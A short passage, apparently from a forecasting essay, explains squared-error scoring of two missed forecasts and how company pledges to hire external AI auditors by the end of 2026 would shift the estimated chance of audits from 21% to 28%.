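An event with a 14% chance happens one time in seven, so a single miss doesn't refute the method. Still, forecasters often score themselves by squaring the gap between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. The 4% and 14% forecasts score 0.002 and 0.73. Their average of 0.37 is worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% both times would have scored.

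The audit forecast did not account for Mythos or for the decision by OpenAI and Anthropic to support an audit, and nobody could have predicted either from the clause itself. Developers' support is easier to watch for. Six large companies have now promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, which would make audits ordinary company practice before the new Congress meets. If they do, it would be reasonable to raise *s* for audits to 0.8 and *e* to 0.1, which would raise the chance from 21% to 28%. If several of them miss the date, the estimate should stay at 21%.
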